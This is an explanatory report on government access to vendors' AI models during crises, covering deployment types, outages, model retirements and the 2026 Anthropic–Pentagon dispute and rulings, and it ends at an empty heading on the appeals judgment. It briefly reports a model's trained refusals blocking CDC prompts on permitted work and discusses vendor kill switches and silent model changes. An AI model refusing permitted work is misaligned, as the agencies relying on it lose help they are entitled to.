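# Government access to AI systems in a crisis and vendors' control over deployment

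## What does it mean for a government to have access to a vendor's AI model?

Government agencies now do part of their work with large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text and can then read, write, sort and increasingly act on a user's behalf. Agencies seldom build these models. They buy the use of a model from the private company that trained it, or from another company that resells it or builds it into a larger product. Both companies count as vendors, though their powers may differ. Most of the controversy concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Government access is about what an agency can count on from its vendor when it badly needs the model, and how much control the vendor keeps after the sale. The issue became a public dispute in 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models,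 and the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) disagreed over two limits on military use.

Suppose a state emergency agency is receiving calls, texts and social media posts during an ice storm faster than its staff can read them. It uses a hosted model, one that runs on somebody else's computers, to sort them into people in danger, blocked roads, duplicates and rumours. Then the model stops responding. The example is invented, but its elements are ordinary. During Winter Storm Fern, Tennessee's emergency agency brought together officials from several departments to process incoming data, and the state is adopting AI for such work (Coil, 2026, *State officials forecast future of data, A.I. in aiding in disaster responses*). In August 2026, StateScoop reported on a count of more than 1,100 AI products for emergency management from over 700 companies, with disaster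 response the most crowded field. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether language models do this work well among the open research questions.

Government access to a vendor's AI model has four parts: permission to use the model, a running service, a model that performs the task, and a stable version. When an agency can't get the help it needs from the model, any of these may be missing. Someone may have closed the agency's account, or the data centre may be down. The model may be running but declining messages because they mention explosives or an overdose. Or the version for which the agency wrote its software may have reached its retirement date. These failures look much alike from the operations centre, but they have different remedies.

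### The four parts of access

Permission comes first from the vendor, through a contract and a usage policy, which sets out what customers may use the model for. A policy can allow most uses and still prohibit a few. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for defence users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

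The government also decides whether its own staff may use a model, and it can withdraw that permission without any action by the vendor. On 27 February 2026, on the President's order, the Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked its employees' access to Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian agencies, suspended every Anthropic model on its shared platform. The servers were still running and the model had not changed.

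The simplest part of access is a running service, which requires computers, power, a network connection and an account in good standing. The service can fail without anyone deciding to stop it.

Whether the model performs the task depends partly on its competence and partly on two separate mechanisms, trained refusals and classifiers. A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. It sits in the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, so changing the contract does not remove it. A classifier is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Whoever operates it can loosen it or turn it off without changing the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had permission to use Claude and a running service throughout, but some of its prompts were refused. The agency was using the general commercial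 version, not the version for government. According to the district court, Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, and nothing in the record suggests malice or even negligence.

The fourth part, a stable version, matters because vendors replace their models often. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, uses the term "version drift" for changes that a provider makes to the model, its filters or the conditions of access. It argues that even an improvement can change which errors a model makes and which requests it will process. Suppose a new version is better on average but ranks "elderly man, no heating" lower than the old one did. The agency's staff, who learned the old version's mistakes, would not yet know about this one.

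Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that the technical swap to a different model on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining the people who rely on the model would take much longer. ASIS International, citing the news site Defense One, adds that operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed in and check again that the replacement behaves as the military expects. For an agency in the middle of an emergency, the time needed for this retraining, reconfiguration and checking matters more than the time needed for the swap.

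### Where the model runs, and what the vendor can still do

How many of these four parts the vendor controls depends a good deal on whose computers run the model.

The vendor has the most control when the agency uses the model through the vendor's own online service. The agency sends text to the vendor's computers and gets text back. For commercial Claude, the district court describes three layers of protection: the model's training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. A vendor that runs the whole system can also change the model version or close the account, limited only by what it has promised.

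On a commercial cloud, a third company stands between the developer and the agency. One example is Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. The developer still sets conditions, which Amazon enforces. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, as it stood in November 2026, some developers require human review of inputs and outputs as a condition of access. For Claude Fable 5 and its two successors, Amazon keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them. If a customer has set its account to keep no data, requests to these models return an error. An agency with a strict confidentiality rule could therefore find a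 model unavailable even though no one had decided to deny it access.

These conditions also change. In June 2026 AWS's *Data retention* page required customers of certain models to let Amazon share their data with the developer; by November Amazon no longer shared any. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page describes an exemption from retention for eligible customers that lasts until 31 December 2026. The same page says that Amazon may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or doesn't answer its questions about possible violations. Amazon sends these questions to the email address on the account, so an agency that misses them during an emergency could be suspended.

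AWS sets a timetable for retiring models on Bedrock. Under its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* rules, which cover older models, a model stays on Bedrock for at least 12 months. For models launched from 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* page gives a notice period of six months in most cases and 45 days in the others. Requests fail after the final date, and Amazon does not automatically move customers to a newer model, according to a May 2026 copy of the page. A customer may, however, arrange privately with the developer to keep the old model. An emergency service that depends on a retiring model could have only 45 days to rewrite and retest its system.

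Isolated government clouds, including the classified ones, are harder to characterise because deployments that look alike from outside can leave the vendor with very different powers. Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security users, leaves Anthropic with little control after delivery. In August 2026 the district court found, on evidence that the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Department has it. A monitoring program scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. To update Claude Gov, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which the Department and the cloud companies test before approving it. Anthropic has no technical way to enforce its usage policy.

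*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety systems, updates the classifiers, keeps engineers with security clearances involved, and can terminate the contract if the government breaks its terms. If both accounts are right, OpenAI kept more technical control over a live system than the vendor the Department had just expelled. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that enforcement in these deals depends less on the contract's wording than on the technical controls the vendor can maintain after deployment. She also points out that a model may reach the military inside another company's platform, as Claude did through the contractor Palantir, so the developer's own agreement with the government may not govern the model's use.

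An agency with a sealed copy still depends on the vendor for newer models, because the copy stays at one version. Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington said at a hearing in May 2026 that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

In the last form of access, the agency has the weights on its own machines, though the developer may keep the model closed to everyone else. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, its supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, writes that an OpenAI representative with armed guards brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases (quoted in *Teun van der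 Weij's Shortform*). One of Keating's interviewees was surprised at "how fast people became dependent on it". Having the weights protects these users against an outage at the vendor but doesn't give them access to o3's successor.

Alternatively, the agency can use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without relying on the developer. *LLM-Assisted Crisis Management* (Otal and Canbaz, 2024) describes using Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to classify social media posts and direct emergency messages, which is nearly the same task as in the ice storm. Llama 2 is old and weak by present standards, but no one can withdraw the copies already downloaded. Open-weight and closed models both retain the refusals they were trained to make. An agency with the right staff can weaken these in an open-weight model through further training, as far as the licence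 allows, whereas with a closed model it would normally need the developer's consent.

| What the vendor can still do | Its own online service | Commercial cloud (Amazon Bedrock) | Isolated government cloud | Weights on the agency's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, through training | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it may train a more permissive version | Yes, unless the agency retrains the model |
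| Filter, through classifiers | Yes | Partly: Amazon runs abuse detection, mostly after the fact | OpenAI's agreement: yes. Claude Gov: no | No, unless the agency runs the filter |
| Monitor use | Yes | Not directly: Amazon reviews where the developer demands it | OpenAI's agreement: yes. Claude Gov: no | No |
| Update | Yes | It offers a new version, and the customer must migrate | OpenAI's agreement: yes, for classifiers. Claude Gov: only by supplying a new model | Only by supplying new weights |
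| Retire a version | Yes | Yes, usually with six months' notice | It can stop offering successors; the rest depends on the contract | It can stop offering successors, but the old copy still runs |
| Switch off | Yes | Not directly: Amazon can suspend a customer | OpenAI's agreement: it can terminate for breach. Claude Gov: no technical means | No technical means |

The last column covers only the vendor's technical power. A vendor that cannot shut a model off may still be able to revoke the licence, and an agency that obeys the law would then have to stop using the model even though it still worked.

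### A crisis in the world and a crisis in supply

The word "crisis" has two meanings in this debate. The first is an event such as a war, a flood or a cyberattack, which raises the government's need for the model but does not in itself affect the model. The second is a loss of supply, which occurs when the account closes, the version expires or the vendor withdraws the model, and which can happen when there is no other emergency. The cut-off of February 2026 was a crisis in supply for civilian offices such as the Office of Personnel Management, which were not involved in any conflict.

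Arguments about access easily conflate a military crisis with one in which the vendor disables or alters its model. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who negotiated for the Department, combined the two in a March 2026 memorandum, quoted by the district court, which warned that Anthropic might try to disable or alter its model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". That could happen only if Anthropic had the means to do it. Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), and by August the government no longer disputed that. The remaining worry is about the next version of the model, which is a real but slower problem and has no special connection with battle.

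Conflating the two crises matters because they support different conclusions. If people are dying in a flood, the emergency agency needs a working tool immediately. That need alone does not mean this vendor must supply this model for every use the agency has in mind, since another system might serve. An emergency also does not invalidate a vendor's reasons for withdrawing a model. If the model is dangerous, it remains dangerous during the flood, although the flood makes its absence far more harmful.

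The agency wants a tool that will work when it is needed, while the vendor wants to prevent uses it judges unsafe and to be able to withdraw a model that proves dangerous.

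## How can reliance on one vendor leave an agency without a working system?

An agency can lose access to its AI model without any disagreement over how to use it. Servers fail, vendors retire old models, companies change hands, and governments sometimes order their own offices to stop using a supplier. If the agency has only one vendor, any of these events can stop its work because it has no replacement ready. The damage depends largely on how much warning the agency gets relative to the time it needs to switch models.

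| Failure | What the agency loses | Warning in recent cases | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | The running service, or part of it | None | The vendor's or the cloud company's engineers |
| Retirement of a version | The model for which it wrote its software | About 60 days on Anthropic's own service | Usually nobody; the agency has to migrate |
| Silent change | The quality its staff had come to expect | None | The vendor, once it finds the cause |
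| Refusal of a task | Help with particular requests | None, unless the agency tested such requests beforehand | The vendor, by retraining the model or loosening a filter |
| Commercial withdrawal | The account, or access to newer models | 76 days in the Cursor case | The vendor, through a new agreement |
| Insolvency or change of ownership | Possibly everything the vendor runs | No fixed period | The new owner or an administrator |
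| Order from the agency's own government | Permission to use the model | None for civilian offices in February 2026 | The government or a court |

### Outages

At 11.36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025, a routine operating-system update began disconnecting OpenAI's GPU servers, which run its models, from the network. According to OpenAI's incident report, the update restarted a network service, which conflicted with another program on the servers and removed the routes they used to send data. The last systems recovered at 3 p.m. the next day, more than 15 hours later.

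The service never went down completely. At the worst point, about 35% of requests to ChatGPT failed, as did about 25% of requests through the API, which other organisations' software uses to reach the models. An emergency office whose software retried failed requests would have had a slow and unreliable tool. OpenAI's engineers received alerts at once, but they had no quick way to reconnect the machines and had to reinstall the system software on many of them. Spare servers give little protection against such a fault if they receive the same scheduled update. OpenAI has since turned off the automatic daily updates.

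Buying a government edition protects an agency from only some outages. On 23 February 2026, a fault lasting about an hour and a half affected both Claude for Government and Anthropic's public services, according to the company's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). On 24 August, a fault lasting 3 hours and 24 minutes affected four Claude models but left the government service running, according to The Free Press Journal's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India*. Anthropic has blamed some of its outages on demand that exceeded its computing capacity. This is a particular concern for emergency agencies because a disaster may send many other users to the same service at the same time.

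### Retired and altered models

When a vendor retires a model, it at least announces the date in advance. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a year old, on 30 November. Requests to the model on Anthropic's own service have failed since that date, according to *Model deprecations*, the company's public list of retirements. Opus 4.5 is due to be retired on 22 January 2027, 60 days after its notice, the minimum Anthropic now promises for publicly released models. The company retires models to free capacity for new ones.

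Anthropic used to give longer notice before retiring a model. In autumn 2024, it promised at least six months for every model except the little-used Claude 1 family, according to an older copy of its *Model Deprecations*. Models whose retirement it announced in January and June 2025 still had about six months, but Sonnet 3.5, whose retirement it announced that August, had 76 days. An agency that had planned around the 2024 policy would have had less than half the time it expected, unless its contract fixed a longer period.

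Other changes come without notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. Product changes caused a second episode the following spring. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the screen appear frozen. Two more changes followed, including an instruction to the model, added on 16 April, to be less wordy. The instruction made the model's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

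Users had complained for six weeks by then, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). In its own account, Anthropic writes that it could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its staff's use nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. An emergency office would probably be no better at detecting such a fault. If a model starts to rank a few urgent messages too low during a storm, staff may attribute the errors to a difficult night rather than to the model.

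Agencies that used the finished product got worse results after the changes of spring 2026, even though the model's weights and the API stayed the same. An agency that called the model directly from its own software would have seen no difference. A contract clause fixing the model version would not have prevented the problem.

### Refusal, withdrawal and changes of ownership

Agencies tend to discover a model's refusals at a bad moment, because unusual requests often trigger them. A model may sort routine messages for months and then refuse to answer questions about a toxic chemical on the day of a spill. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered refusals in 2025, the vendor was willing to help, but even then someone has to find the cause. Wei and Shu point out that an agency that knows the system only from the vendor's documents may be unable to work out why the system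 suppressed an answer. Without knowing the cause, the agency can't tell whether it needs a retrained model or just a looser filter.

A vendor that withdraws for commercial reasons normally leaves its customers more time. Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion and completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. This mainly affected private developers, but an agency that had bought the editor would have faced the same problem.

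OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI proposed to end the service on 12 November, after 76 days, the longest notice the contract provided. In the meantime it would supply no future models, including its forthcoming Astra. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, since Musk's companies had broken agreements before. Rivalry may also have played a part. SpaceX was training a model with Cursor to compete with OpenAI and others, according to Fortune (2026), and Musk had sued OpenAI and lost in May.

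When the 12 November cut-off date came, OpenAI extended the service instead, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement adds protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

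So the editor's users kept their existing models throughout. Had the cut-off gone ahead, they could still have connected their own paid OpenAI accounts to the editor, but an agency might need a new purchase and a new security review before it could do the same. Because nobody could have known in September that the companies would settle, a prudent agency would have started to migrate and spent money preparing for a loss that did not happen. Wei and Shu argue that once an institution has built its work around one family of models, even the possibility of withdrawal strengthens the supplier's bargaining position, including on price.

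A vendor can also change owners without any interruption. In summer 2025 the Defense Department gave xAI and three other companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). By May 2026 xAI had become part of SpaceX, and SpaceX was on the Department's list of suppliers for classified networks.

Insolvency would be harder to plan for. An administrator might sell the weights, keep the service going for a while to preserve its value, or switch it off to save the cost of computing. A notice period helps little if the company can no longer pay for its servers. Some of the large developers also depend on their investors for those servers. Grogan (2026) reports in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by late 2024 and Microsoft about $13 billion to OpenAI, and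 that both developers spend heavily on their investors' clouds. His conclusion that this financing is collapsing is weakly supported and hard to reconcile with the $30 billion he says Anthropic raised in February 2026. The ties themselves matter more for an agency, because a quarrel or a financial shock at one of these companies could affect the other.

An order from an agency's own government can take effect faster than anything a vendor does, as civilian offices found in the cut-off of February 2026. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products. The finding barred both the Department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products, according to a Reuters report in ARY News, *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026). Because the bar covers contractors, an agency can also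 lose a product made by a company that nobody has accused of anything, and no promise from the vendor can protect the agency against such an order.

### Why switching takes so long

Sixty days may not be enough time to change models, because the agency has usually adjusted its software to the old model, and small differences in the new one are enough to break it. Sometimes the change takes little more than editing one name in a settings file, and then sixty days is plenty.

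The temperature setting controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and organisations that want repeatable answers often set it low. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any value other than the default, and in October 2026 Anthropic released a version of its API that no longer accepts the setting for any model. An agency that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to the recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5, and left a low temperature in its software would have received an error message instead of an answer. Anthropic advises guiding the model through the prompt instead, so the agency would have to rewrite and retest its prompts.

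Testing takes people as well as time. The agency needs a set of past cases, staff who can judge the new answers, and a way to tell whether the new model makes different mistakes. Anthropic's tests missed a decline that its users had noticed, so a quick comparison before a deadline may miss one too. Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before the retirement date.

Customers who replace a retired model may also have to migrate again soon. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make, whose software connects other companies' programs, warned customers that any automated workflow still using Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date, and recommended Opus 4.6 instead. Anthropic guarantees Opus 4.6 only until 5 February 2027, so a customer who switched on the last possible day could count on less than eight months before the next migration.

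On classified networks, the agency must also obtain security approval. The Defense Department sorts its computing environments by impact level. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information, level 6 covers secret data, and level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). When the Department announced eight suppliers for levels 6 and 7 in May 2026, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all of them had full authorisation or some were still on expedited paths towards it, and the Department did not answer its questions. An agency may therefore sign an agreement some time before it has a model it can use. Other federal agencies follow different security rules, so they may have to repeat part of the approval process.

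Staff habits are harder to see and may take longest to change. Within five months, more than 1.3 million people on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for unclassified work, had sent tens of millions of prompts and set up hundreds of thousands of agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. The Department's figures do not show how many of these agents rely on one company's model, but somebody would have to check each important one after a switch. Lauren Kahn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that people who can compare several models learn faster that the systems don't all work the same way. Staff who have used only one model lack that experience when they have to change. Wei and Shu expect a similar effect in procurement, with officials adapting their expectations over time to what the dominant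 model does and does not do.

### From the agency to the developer

An agency may not know which model it depends on. In late 2024 Anthropic joined with Palantir, a company that builds data systems for governments, to bring Claude to US intelligence and defence users on Amazon's cloud. Suppose an analyst asks a Palantir program for a summary of the morning's reports. The analyst sees one product, but Palantir's software passes the text to Claude, which Anthropic trained and which runs on Amazon's computers.

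Any of these companies can cause the analyst's summary to fail. Palantir might redesign the program or lose its contract. AWS might have an outage or retire the version, and Anthropic might stop supplying successors. If the agency has an agreement only with Palantir, it has no direct claim on the others and perhaps no right to hear from them.

An agency that uses a model through another company's platform may not get direct notice from the developer when the model is being retired. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells those on other platforms to check which dates apply to them. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 on its own service until 15 June 2026. Snowflake, a data platform that builds other companies' models into its own tools, gave 1 May as its last date for the model in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, only 17 days after Anthropic had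 announced the retirement. An agency that used Opus 4 through Snowflake but planned around Anthropic's date would have seen its queries fail 45 days earlier than it expected.

Hidden dependence also makes a backup supplier less useful than it looks. An agency might buy a second product from another company and discover only when Claude becomes unavailable that both products depend on it.

### How concentrated is supply to US agencies?

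At the start of 2026, the US military depended almost entirely on one vendor, Anthropic, for frontier AI on classified networks. The Defense Department had contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and in December 2025 it had opened GenAI.mil with several partners. Of those original partners, only Anthropic also had models in the Department's classified work, through Palantir, according to DefenseScoop. Los Alamos had been running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network since 2025, but it belongs to the Department of Energy. When the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, its classified users stood to lose the only frontier model they had already built into their work.

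The list then grew quickly. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that the Department was already using OpenAI and SpaceX before the announcement of 1 May 2026, and that news of Google's agreement had come out earlier that week. The announcement also named NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS. Early reports counted six or seven companies, and Oracle brought the total to eight, not including Anthropic.

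Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC that day that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The Department's statement also presented having more vendors as a way to avoid lock-in, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Kahn called the expansion "long overdue".

However, the eight companies do not supply eight interchangeable models. Michael described Microsoft and AWS as infrastructure companies, and Oracle is also chiefly a cloud provider in this market. Without these three, five model suppliers remain: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, NVIDIA and Reflection. Five is still a large improvement on one, but an office benefits only if a second model is authorised on its network and its staff have tested that model on their own tasks. The announcement gave no figures for either.

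Civilian dependence is harder to judge from these events. The February 2026 cut-off showed that civilian offices were using Claude, but not how much of their work had stopped. Counting the people who lost a login would understate dependence at any agency that also used Claude inside another company's product.

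## What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and what have the courts decided?

The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon grew out of a plan to use Claude more widely. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic already held a Top Secret facility clearance, which had taken 18 months of vetting, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. That autumn the two sides began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Department wanted Anthropic to replace all the restrictions in its usage policy with an any-lawful-use term, which permits any use that is legal. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

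Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. He also worried that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended. Amodei offered several times to help the Department move to another vendor if it wanted one without these limits.

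The Department saw the dispute as one over who decides how the military may use AI. Its Secretary, Pete Hegseth, held that the law limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. In January 2026 he ordered any-lawful-use language into the Department's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that no vendor would hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

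Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Department wanted.

### The posts of 27 February and the formal finding

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

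Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months. Anthropic later pointed out to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, that this contradicted the requirement that contractors stop using Claude immediately, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Civilian agencies complied quickly, and some did much more than close accounts. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models, and Homeland Security set up firewall blocks. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

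The Department prepared the formal documents after the announcement. Michael dated his four-page risk memorandum 2 March. Hegseth made the formal finding the next day, and on 4 March Anthropic received notices under two different statutes. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The Department's Chief Information Officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The district court dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it to 6 March.

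### The Department's reasons, and Claude's use in operations

Michael's memorandum contains the government's whole contemporaneous case. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude, and wrote that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate. He also wrote that a manageable business negotiation had turned into a security threat as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operations, became "increasingly hostile" through the press, and questioned a military use of its technology.

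The allegation that Anthropic sought an approval role is based on a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. The district court treated this as an offer to loosen the policy and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations. Both readings are understandable, because an offer to consider exceptions softens an absolute ban, but an officer who has to call a company for permission during an operation might well consider that a veto.

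According to Bot Mutiny, press reports that Anthropic filed in court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the secret operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. In the California case, the government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that he had no objection to the use, and Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use.

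The military's use of Claude in operations is well established. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April 2026 that the Department had done so since 2024, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Much less is known about what Claude did. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's general assurance that humans make the final calls, which does not describe any one system's work. The California findings do not describe Claude's part in the Maduro operation either.

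### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, both on 9 March. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under the 2018 supply-chain law, but as an appeals court it generally can't be the first to hear the company's other claims. Anthropic therefore challenged that designation in the D.C. Circuit and brought its other claims in the federal district court in San Francisco.

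| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
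| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology products that agencies and their contractors use |
| Less intrusive measures | The Secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | In advance, unless there is an urgent national security interest |
| Reviewing court | District court | D.C. Circuit only |
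| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost 2-1, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic's conduct was the same in both cases: it openly refused a contract term, and it uses training to shape what each new Claude model will and won't do. Under section 3252, the government had to show that this conduct amounted to sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and a company that announces its refusal in advance hardly fits that description. Section 4713 does not require the person to be an adversary. If "manipulate" can mean simply controlling how a product works, a developer manipulates its model whenever it trains it, and a model trained to decline a task denies the user that function. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. The two results therefore do not contradict each other in how they read the statutes.

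### Judge Lin's rulings in California

Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026 that blocked the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. The injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February. The Department could still stop using Claude and change vendors, as long as it did so lawfully.

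Lin's final ruling of 27 August rests mainly on the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found a retaliatory motive in officials' own statements. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed the company's dealings with the press among the reasons for considering it a risk. The usage restrictions, by contrast, had been in place for two years without anyone in the Department recording a supply-chain concern, and the threat of a designation came up only after the dispute became public.

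The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin answered by citing another filing, in which the government said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She inferred that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had signed. This seems the weaker part of her reasoning, because the filing is a litigation position from months later, whereas Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February let Anthropic avoid punishment by accepting the term. Her point about scale is much stronger. A buyer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it without barring it from agencies that have no security role or forbidding thousands of private firms to deal with it.

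The scale of the government's response also affected which legal test applied. Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that a government-wide ban and boycott went far beyond managing a contract and was an exercise of sovereign power. She added that Anthropic would also win under the test more lenient to the government.

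Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because the company learned the factual basis for its designation only by suing. The lack of notice probably mattered, since the company could have told Michael at once that it had no kill switch. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August about Hesai, a firm that the government had listed as a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit had required notice and a chance to reply before the listing, unless there was a specific reason for urgency.

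Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts. The Department's own 2012 instructions had described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The district court also found serious procedural faults. The Department's rules call for a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was running the negotiation. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they were inadequate, but his letters did not discuss this. Michael wrote his analysis one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. The procedural faults and this timing together persuaded Lin that the stated reasons were a pretext.

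Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic fared worst. The government conceded that no statute authorised it and did not try to defend it. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done nothing, or taken only interim steps, in response to his order.

### The D.C. Circuit's judgment

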